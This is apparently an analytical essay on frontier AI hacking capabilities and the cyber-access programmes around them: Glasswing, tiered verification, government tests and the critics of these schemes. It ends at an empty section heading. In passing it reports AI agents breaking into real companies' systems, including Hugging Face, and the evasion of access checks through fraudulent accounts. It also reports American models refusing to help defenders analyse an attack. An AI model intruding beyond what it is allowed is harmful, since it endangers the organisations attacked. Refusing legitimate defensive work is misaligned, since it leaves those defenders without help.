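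The developers can reply that the gap closed within months, although nobody at Anthropic was trying to close it. That is decent evidence that the two skills grow together as models improve. It is weaker evidence that developers can't remove the attacking skill, since they may be able to remove a skill they never sought. Anthropic's released models don't settle this, because the company blocks the skill instead of removing it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, these are the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, fine-tuned a version of GPT-5.4 to be "cyber-permissive", according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). That may mean only that the model refuses less often, but a company that trains a model specially for security work can't call all of that model's usefulness to attackers a by-product.

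Developers can also design a product for defence, even if they can't separate the model's defensive abilities from its offensive ones. In August 2026 Anthropic let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, where they can't prompt the model themselves but receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) presents this as much less risky than direct access, because a user can't steer the model towards writing an exploit. Some risk remains, because an attacker could pretend to maintain a widely used open-source library, submit it, and receive a list of its unpatched flaws. Still, if this design works, a developer can help many customers secure their software without giving them direct access to a model that can write exploits.

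### The rival around the corner

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models in Mythos's class within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Other estimates were similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis by the think tank IAPS, put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. It also cited a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor said defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, caught up. These forecasts would overstate the time defenders have if rival or smaller models could already do much of the same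 work.

Anthropic also has some control over when the defenders' head start ends. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that on 28 May Anthropic announced it would release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for such a release. Fable 5 went on general sale that month, with a block on dual-use security work. The release didn't shorten the head start if that block holds, but if attackers can get round it, Anthropic itself ended the head start months before the rivals it had warned about were expected to. Similarly, OpenAI presented its April programme as preparation for more capable models that it would itself release over the following months.

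The main objection to "someone else will build it" is that every developer can make the same argument. If two companies each speed up because they expect the other to arrive soon, both forecasts come true, and each can point to the other as proof. A launch also shows competitors that the capability can be built and that customers will pay for it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) even treats the new danger as a reason to race, concluding that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

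Developers reply that one company's restraint wouldn't stop the others and might leave the lead to somebody less careful. This argument is strong if the next company would publish its model for anyone to download. It is weaker between Anthropic and OpenAI, which announced restricted security models within about a week of each other in April. If both would have given defenders early access, the public gains little from one getting there first.

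If the forecast is correct, a company's decision adds less harm than it seems to, because much of the harm would have happened anyway. Some people will think that is enough to justify the decision. Others hold that a company is responsible for what it does, whatever its rivals would have done, just as an arms dealer is responsible for a sale that another dealer would have made.

### Giving defenders more than attackers

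Developers describe their programmes as a way of making the skill more useful to defenders than to attackers. The general theory, known as differential access, predates Glasswing. It starts from the observation that refusing everybody also does harm, because honest defenders go without while attackers may steal a model, use an open one slightly behind the best, or (if they work for a state) build their own.

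Under the theory, access should depend on how dangerous the model's skills are. For low-risk skills, the developer should promote access by releasing them openly and helping defenders adopt them. For riskier skills, it should manage access by checking who users are, limiting what each can do and watching for misuse. For the most dangerous skills, it should deny access by default and admit only a few users, who in the extreme case would be limited to governments and the developer's staff.

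Access also depends on how securely the user can handle a powerful model and how much other people rely on the user's work. A large cloud provider scores highly on both. Customers rely heavily on a rural water company, but it may have nobody who can run the model safely, so it needs a finished service. One proposal is for a single operator, perhaps a government, to keep the most dangerous model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences. Such an operator wouldn't have to make a profit.

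The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* puts much of this into practice. Its three tiers include the same models but relax the safeguards by different amounts.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
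| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for stricter tiers must also meet higher security requirements, including background checks on staff. An organisation doesn't qualify for the highest tier just because it is important. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access. This makes sense because a power company mainly has to confirm and fix flaws, and can hire a testing firm to write exploits.

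A head start under any such scheme helps only if defenders finish their repairs in time, and only against attackers who don't yet have the skill. A criminal gang that relies on public tools probably needs to wait for Anthropic's rivals, but a state with expert hackers and its own models may not.

### A head start in weeks

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software that a group of hospitals uses. (The numbers are illustrative.) Attackers will have a comparable model in 26 weeks, the lower end of Anthropic's forecast. The software's makers need 4 weeks to find and confirm the flaws, and then repair 30 a week. The hospitals take another 6 weeks to install each patch.

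Only patches that the makers finish by week 20 are running in the hospitals by week 26. That gives the makers 16 weeks of useful repair work, enough for 480 flaws. The other 520 are still open when attackers catch up. The makers have already published patches for 180 of these, which attackers can study. The hospitals close the last gap early in week 44. In general, the number of flaws still open when attackers catch up is

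N − r·(L − F − D)

where N is the number of flaws, r the number repaired per week, L the lead in weeks, F the time needed to find the flaws and D the time needed to install a patch. The result can't be less than zero or more than N.

| Change to the starting numbers | Flaws still open when attackers catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 520 |
| Finding takes 2 weeks instead of 4 | 460 |
| Installing takes 2 weeks instead of 6 | 400 |
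| Makers repair 60 flaws a week instead of 30 | 40 |
| The lead is 52 weeks instead of 26 | 0 |
| The lead is 12 weeks instead of 26 | 940 |

With these numbers, a better flaw-finder hardly helps, while doubling the speed of repair nearly solves the problem. Anthropic similarly wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. When it announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Anthropic also allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and publishing the details, which is nearly three-quarters of a six-month lead.

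A head start too short to fix every flaw can still be worth having. Makers would normally fix the worst flaws first, so the 520 that remain should be less dangerous on average than the 480 they repaired. But the example assumes that nobody writes new flawed code in the meantime.

The same model gives a rough test of whether a launch that speeds up the race does more harm than good. One flaw-week is one flaw that stays open for a week after attackers can find it. With the starting numbers, the launch results in about 4,500 flaw-weeks. If the developer had held back and a rival had released a comparable model to everybody at once in week 40, all 1,000 flaws would have been open that day, and the same repair work would have left about 26,700 flaw-weeks. The launch therefore leaves defenders far less exposed, even though it brings the danger forward by 14 weeks.

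That result depends on the rival being careless. If the rival would also have given defenders a 26-week head start, the total would have been 4,500 flaw-weeks either way, and the early launch would only have made the same trouble come sooner. The result also assumes defenders would have done nothing before week 40, although they could have started repairs with older models. Carlini and colleagues advised companies without access to Mythos Preview to do that, and thought those new to such tools could probably find many hundreds of flaws with models already on sale.

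### Who gains when both sides have the model

The developers expect defenders to be better off even after their head start runs out. Scholars of conflict call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. The theory, usually credited to the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that rivals have less reason to attack when technology makes defence easier. On land, a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Many writers think attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but others disagree. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side and concluded that there was no single answer to whether AI would favour offence or defence.

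Defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens inside them, while an intruder has to get past every layer of protection. AI could add to these advantages, because software makers can use a model to check their code before release. Attackers choose the target and the moment, and need to succeed only once. Lohn also counts the defender's need for reliability as an advantage for attackers, and AI may make it matter more. A criminal can profit from an exploit that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital can't install patches that break one machine in ten. An error-prone model may therefore be useful to attackers before defenders can trust it to repair software unsupervised.

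Carlini and colleagues support their optimism with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed millions of random inputs to other software and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of securing open-source software. The comparison is encouraging, but a fuzzer only reports crashes, and turning a crash into an attack takes rare skill. Mythos Preview can also write the attack. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

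There is less disagreement about the near future. Carlini and colleagues themselves warned that attackers could gain in the short term if developers released models carelessly. CyberScoop reported that the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, three bodies that publish security guidance, thought organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" at first by attackers who use AI to outpace patching. According to IAPS's analysis, this is because attackers have stronger incentives and face fewer barriers to automating their work. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out two months before Mythos Preview and did not settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Even if defenders gain in the long run, the first couple of years could be bad, probably most of all for hospitals and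 schools that can't afford security staff.

### Who pays for the defence

Anthropic's announcements about Glasswing don't discuss profit, so its case for charging has to rest on its prices and the size of the job. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, with a thousand runs of Mythos Preview that cost just under $20,000 in total. At that price, the $100 million in Glasswing credits would buy about 5,000 such searches. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 of them each ran one search on that scale, the total cost would be about $4 billion. No company is likely to give that much away, so others would have to pay for at least some of it.

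That doesn't mean the developer has to profit. If computing costs Anthropic about 55% of what it charges, as its accounts indicate, it could provide those searches at cost for $2.2 billion. The developer might answer that the other $1.8 billion helps pay for safeguards and the next model, but Anthropic could pay for its safeguards out of its coding revenue, which is far larger than its security revenue is ever likely to be. It is also fairer to charge customers who buy a dangerous general model for making it safe than to charge hospitals that never wanted it.

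The free credits also win customers who will find it hard to leave. Once the Glasswing credits run out, partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund is nearly nine times the size of its cash donations under Glasswing, but consists entirely of Claude credits. The defence of such gifts is that a patch is just as useful when the donor has mixed motives, and it also protects people who will never buy anything from Anthropic. But a developer that only wanted to get software repaired would let the maintainers choose between credits and cash.

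In April, Anthropic suggested a way to partly separate the defence from its own sales. It wrote that an independent body with members from business and government might be the best home for work like Glasswing in the medium term. In October, it announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest tier of its own Cyber Verification Program.

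## The objection that developers decide who is protected

Some critics accept that the danger is real and that the developers mean well, but still object to developers deciding who is protected. When a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, whoever supplies it chooses whose software gets repaired first. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made that choice themselves.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a policy analysis published that spring, predicted that schools, hospitals and utilities unable to afford the best defences would move to services run by a few large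 companies with early access. Those customers might well be safer, but those few companies would then be responsible for much of the world's security.

In Intelligencer's *Worried About AI?*, New York magazine columnist John Herrman made the economic version of the argument. He compared AI to personal computers, which gave hackers more to attack and so created a large trade in antivirus software and security work. Herrman saw nothing conspiratorial in this. But he worried that with AI, the companies whose models create the new demand are also best placed to meet it, and he counted only three that were credibly near the frontier. He added that this outcome was far from certain.

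### Who got in

By June, Glasswing had admitted about 200 organisations, at most one in a thousand of the defenders that Anthropic expects to need such tools. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage a break-in could do, which is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool but favours large organisations. The criterion also left room for judgement. Madhavi Singh, writing on antitrust law for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, noted that Meta and Oracle were missing from the launch list and that nobody outside the company knew how Anthropic had decided what counted as critical.

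JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. A month later, European banks still lacked full access, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos*, 2026). Few power, water and healthcare companies were included until the June expansion. The Linux Foundation represented open-source projects among the launch partners, and individual maintainers could apply through a separate Anthropic programme.

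The repairs have gone largely to Glasswing partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, while Anthropic's scans of open-source software found 5,500 between April and October. The partners' total is probably too low, since it comes from a survey of only some of them, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But the comparison exaggerates the advantage of being a partner, because partners own a great deal of code and one patch to an open-source library can protect thousands of organisations.

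### Europe's wait

The best-documented complaints come from European governments. In April, Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil* relayed a Politico report that all of Anthropic's launch partners were American. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic but had not tested Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it and published the results. A spokesman for the Dutch cybersecurity agency said it was hard to verify the impact of the reported flaws without technical details.

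Claudia Plattner, who heads the BSI, said that the future availability of such tools had deep implications for national and European sovereignty. Yoshua Bengio found it deeply worrying that technology companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risk. Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, criticised Europe, saying it had no plan for securing access to frontier AI.

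By early May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. It also signalled that from August new legal powers would let it demand access to such models to assess their risks. In late May Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and some news reports soon listed ENISA as a member. But the terms were still open. According to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“*, one unsettled question was what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model.

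That question would make any foreign agency cautious, because a defender who runs another company's model on its code may reveal its weaknesses to the supplier. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* cites a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside America's National Security Agency to adapt Mythos, possibly for attacks on foreign networks. If so, European officials have to trust a company that helps another government break into computers.

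ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the launch of Mythos Preview, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds, citing an unnamed source, that Britain's institute did not get 5.1 either. An institution that gets one model evidently isn't guaranteed access to the next.

### A second gatekeeper in Washington

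The US government was also partly responsible for these delays. Just Security cited reports that the White House was resisting a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. Anthropic then added about 150 in June, after weeks of work with the government. Ten days later, the government forced it to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had found weaknesses in the safeguards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. About two weeks later, they let a small group of American security companies use Mythos 5 again.

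Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin also reported that the order cut off ENISA, which seems to have been offered a model but not to have been using it yet.

Anthropic now reviews every application for its highest tier in collaboration with the US government. In this case, government involvement narrowed access and shifted it towards American organisations, although critics' objection is to private control. A European hospital has no vote in Washington or on Anthropic's board.

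Organisations in China and Russia are even worse off. Just Security points out that they will still be exposed when attackers get comparable models, unless they buy software and services from companies with early access. It expects this to push Chinese developers to catch up faster, by copying American models if necessary.

### Security companies that depend on a developer

A security company with early access gets a head start on its competitors in repairing its own products, learning what the model is good at, and building the model into what it sells. Companies treat access as a selling point. The security vendor Tanium opens *Glasswing*, a page offering product demonstrations, with "We tested Mythos on our own environment". The product chief of another vendor, ArmorCode, told SecurityBrief US that verified access let its teams reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary would, and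 so give customers a more accurate picture of their risks.

These are advertisements, and they don't show that either company won a customer because of its access. CrowdStrike's and Palo Alto Networks' shares rose on the day of the Glasswing announcement, which suggests that investors expected an advantage. Singh expects companies outside the security industry to gain one too. Google could use Mythos to repair its browser while the makers of competing browsers waited, and attackers would find the competitors easier targets once such models became widely available. This is plausible, but she gives no example of it happening.

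There is better evidence of how much a customer's access tier affects what the same model will do. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, five times each, with the safeguards set for different customers. The safeguards for customers without special access blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access, and 34 with Red Team Access. Defense users aren't supposed to carry out such attacks, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary repair work. But a penetration-testing firm with only Defense Access would struggle to compete with one that has Red Team Access and the same model.

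Developers also compete with the security companies they supply. When Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security in August, it said the model was only "coming soon" to partners' tools. As with Claude Security, users of those tools wouldn't be able to prompt the model, so safety doesn't explain why Anthropic's own product got it first. Anthropic may simply have found it quicker to connect the model to its own software.

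By October Anthropic was accepting applications for such products, each of which needs separate approval. Applicants must explain what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. Anthropic therefore learns about products that may compete with Claude Security, and decides whether they can use its model with fewer safeguards. None of the critics above alleges that Anthropic has turned down a product to protect its own, but a vendor might still hesitate to describe an unreleased product to a competitor.

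Lock-in, where customers find it hard to leave a supplier, is still mostly a prediction. The research firm Forrester wrote that Mythos had made Anthropic a "core dependency" for many security vendors, at least until the next capable model came out. CrowdStrike belongs to Glasswing and is also building OpenAI's model into its main platform, so a large vendor can evidently use two suppliers. A smaller vendor would have to pass another developer's checks and rebuild its product. The June order showed one risk of dependence, since customers who relied on Mythos 5 or Fable 5 abruptly lost access through no fault of their own.

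### What applicants must prove

In October Anthropic replaced its selection by invitation with published requirements. For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID, and perhaps a live selfie, and must describe their security work. A firm that wants Red Team Access can show, for example, that it has a recent credit in its own name for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Smaller firms without such proof can qualify if they have:

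- been registered for at least a year;
- public information about their testing services;
- at least two testers with recognised certificates;
- a client reference, contract or test report from the past twelve months.

These requirements are fairly modest, and they take small firms into account. But individuals, including skilled freelancers, can't apply for Red Team Access. A new firm with one brilliant tester and no public record would probably be rejected too. Red Team applicants must also control the devices their staff use, which is easier for a company with an IT department. In October, high demand was making reviews take longer than the two-week target.

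A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the published rules provide no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic. The company can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Such terms are normal in software contracts, but they are riskier for a hospital or utility that has come to rely on the model.

### Any gate needs a gatekeeper

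Developers reply that wider access would also arm attackers. The Next Web argues that restricting these models would delay defensive tools for America's allies, while leaving them unrestricted would give its adversaries offensive tools sooner. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on the answers. The Claude models involved were general ones, not Mythos, but the scale shows how easily a determined customer can get past light checks. Just Security reports that even under the small Glasswing programme, at least one group obtained unauthorised access to Mythos through an Anthropic vendor.

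A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each approved user has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an intruder in, independently of the others. With n users, the chance of at least one intrusion is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That comes to about 5% for 50 users, 18% for 200 and more than 99% for 5,000. A stolen login does less damage than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can notice the misuse and close the account. But a developer with thousands of users should expect some misuse every year, so it has to monitor its users or withhold the model's most dangerous capabilities from most of them.

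Anthropic and OpenAI began with different answers to this problem. Anthropic's short list of important institutions was bound to leave out deserving defenders that the company had never heard of. OpenAI's identity checks were more open to newcomers but could not establish what those people intended. Such checks can deter criminals who fear being traced, but they do much less to stop a government that can put forward real people with real documents.

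By October each company had both kinds of gate. Anthropic had opened Defense Access to individuals, and OpenAI reserved Daybreak Red for approved applicants. This seems better than either original approach, because most defenders can qualify under published rules while only a few get the riskiest capabilities. It only partly answers the objection, because someone still has to choose those few. A government or an independent body could choose them, but either would also have to turn people away, and the June order suggests that a government may exclude defenders outside its borders.

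### Competition law

Singh thinks Glasswing may break Section 1 of America's Sherman Act, which bans companies from making agreements that restrain trade. She worries that the partners could coordinate their behaviour by sharing technical information privately, and that leaving out their rivals could amount to a collective refusal to deal. The second claim needs evidence that the partners agreed to exclude a rival. But Anthropic appears to have chosen the partners itself, and a supplier acting alone generally has much more freedom to pick its customers.

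The concern about secrecy has also weakened since she wrote. In May Anthropic loosened its confidentiality terms so that partners could share findings with outside companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic said partners had asked for the original restrictions.

Singh suggested that the companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, a formal opinion on whether the department would challenge a planned collaboration. Medical suppliers obtained such letters quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2026, before Glasswing existed, the department and the Federal Trade Commission began a public consultation on new guidance for collaborations between competitors.

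It is unclear whether any competition authority has taken up her argument. In the closest European proceedings, the Commission was planning in early December 2026 to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI under the EU's AI Act, according to newmoney's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις από μοντέλα AI*, which cited Bloomberg. The investigations would concern break-ins by the companies' own agents, not whom the companies admit to their programmes, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual turnover. The Commission had so far sent only requests for information, and the decision could slip to January.

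## Whether the danger is as great as developers say

Anyone who sells protection gains when buyers overrate the danger, so the developers' warnings can't show how large it is. The warnings also combine three claims that need different evidence: that the newest models can carry out serious attacks by themselves, that only the seller's models can do so, and that attackers are already doing more damage because of AI. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

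### Tests by a government institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the government, often before release. It relies on developers' cooperation for early access, but it sells neither models nor defences.

AISI's simpler tests are self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level puzzles. A year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* notes that its success rate on easier puzzles, more than 85%, was close to those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

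Mythos Preview stood out in longer tasks. AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look around to complete control. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

The simulation lacked much of what protects a real company, including active defenders and defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. The model also began with access to the network, which a real intruder has to obtain first. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had such access. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck among the ordinary computers,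 so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial machinery.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both simulations and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones. AISI then needed a harder test and spent five months on Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

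| Reported | Model | Simulation | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
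| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. One version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and the other in six. If they were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 37% of the time. The December results are much harder to explain by luck. A model that could solve Zero Energy three times in four would succeed in twelve straight runs only about 3% of the time.

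AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is unclear by how much. Only six of the institute's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability.

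### What the hardest test leaves open

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than many real networks would be. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had disabled the models' usual safeguards. The network ran automated protective software, but no person or AI responded to the attack. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today.

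AISI also misconfigured the simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The next version will test separately how well a model gets into a network and what it does once inside.

Help Net Security reports that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could each also improve the models' results. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

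Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence. Haigh wrote that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

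The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents had already shown that models can get into some real companies' systems, and AISI's tests show that those successes weren't a fluke. It is still unknown how often the models would beat an alert security team. AISI had no product to sell, yet its prediction underestimated the models, which counts against the idea that developers simply exaggerated the capability.

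### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The security firm AISLE challenged Anthropic on whether anybody needs Mythos to find such flaws. Within days of the Glasswing announcement, it tested inexpensive models on the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, described the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

AISLE isolated the function (a self-contained block of code) containing each flaw and asked eight models to assess it. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted Anthropic's main example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder. One model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third rated the code robust.

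A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of these models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated his check, and the six models it ran three times each raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one of the six was right every time.

False alarms matter little when somebody has already picked out the right function, but a great deal when a model has to search a whole program. Let p be the share of functions that contain a serious flaw, d the share of flawed functions that the model catches, and f the share of sound functions that it wrongly flags. The fraction of its alarms that are real is then

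d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed, and the model flags all ten. If it also flags two-thirds of the sound functions, as in AISLE's 18 runs, it raises about 66,700 alarms, and only one in 6,700 is real. If it flags 1% of the sound functions, it raises about 1,010 alarms, and about one in a hundred is real.

Two-thirds is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the repaired function in this test looks almost exactly like the flawed one, and Fort suspects that the prompt nudged the models towards finding something. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the test, compared it to telling a needle from a single straw, which is much easier than finding a needle in a haystack.

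Fort largely accepts this. He calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve by themselves, since AISLE gave them the right code and sometimes hints. He replies that a well-designed system selects the relevant code automatically, checks each alarm afterwards, and uses a model cheap enough to run over all the code. That is a reasonable argument about how to build a product, but his test didn't include such a system.

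The test also provides little evidence about attacks. AISLE asked the models how somebody might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and their answers were often sensible. None produced Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest practical step. Several proposed alternatives, but AISLE gave the models no tools and did not test the proposals.

AISLE's full system provides better evidence that other companies can do this work. Fort says the system has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 software projects since mid-2025. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counts three published flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same FreeBSD release cycle. In a reply to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he claims that Mythos found one flaw in the file-transfer tool cURL and that AISLE found six more afterwards.

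Outsiders can check such public records, though Fort chose the comparisons. His system uses several companies' models, including Anthropic's. The record therefore suggests that nobody needs Mythos in particular to find serious flaws, but it doesn't show that the small models from his test would be enough.

AISLE sells a system that competes with the developers' products, and its article *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* uses the test to promote specialised systems. AISLE gains if customers think the system around a model matters more than the model, just as Anthropic gains if they think the opposite.

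### Bruce Schneier's changing assessment

AISLE's test persuaded many people. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists several well-known sceptics who cited it, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, the writer Cal Newport, and the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier. Schneier's view is the most useful to follow because he has called the warnings both a publicity exercise and essentially true.

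In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, posted on his blog Schneier on Security on 13 April 2026, Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. But he accepted that the new models wrote working exploits without human help, and he had no doubt that the upheaval people feared would come. He thought defenders had an advantage for now, because an AI could find a flaw and fix it more easily than it could find and exploit one.

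Later that month, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* objected that Anthropic had shown the public only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time. But it hadn't disclosed how often the unfiltered model reported flaws that weren't there. That rate matters, as the formula above shows, because a model can work almost unsupervised only if it raises few false alarms. Otherwise, experts still have to sort through its output.

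By May, Schneier was more suspicious of Anthropic's motives and more worried about the danger. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* argued that Mythos was expensive to run, that Anthropic seemed to lack the resources for a general release, and that hinting at unproven capabilities was a good way to raise the company's valuation. If he was right, Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate even if it never earned much from security products. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general sale in June, but that doesn't show whether he was right, because it could mean either that the company had found enough computing power or that its safeguards had improved.

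"Nonetheless, the truth is scary," Schneier went on. Finding and exploiting flaws now seemed easier to him than finding and fixing them, the reverse of what he had written a month earlier. The difference may be that he was now counting the many systems that can't be patched or that nobody patches. He still expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run.

In April, Schneier called it sensible to let the makers of the most widely used software patch first. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he turned against limits on who may use a model. In Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he called them futile because a company's technical lead now lasted only a few months. He also thought they hurt defenders. Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because the American developers' models refused to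 help.

Schneier, however, overstated what AISLE's test showed. In July he wrote that AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's results with a smaller model and a "more sophisticated harness" (the software that surrounds a model and directs its work). But Fort had written that the models answered plain queries without a harness. AISLE's test therefore can't support Schneier's claim that lots of models could have carried out the Hugging Face attack. The Zero Energy results also suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed a test that its successor passed every time.

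### How long a lead lasts

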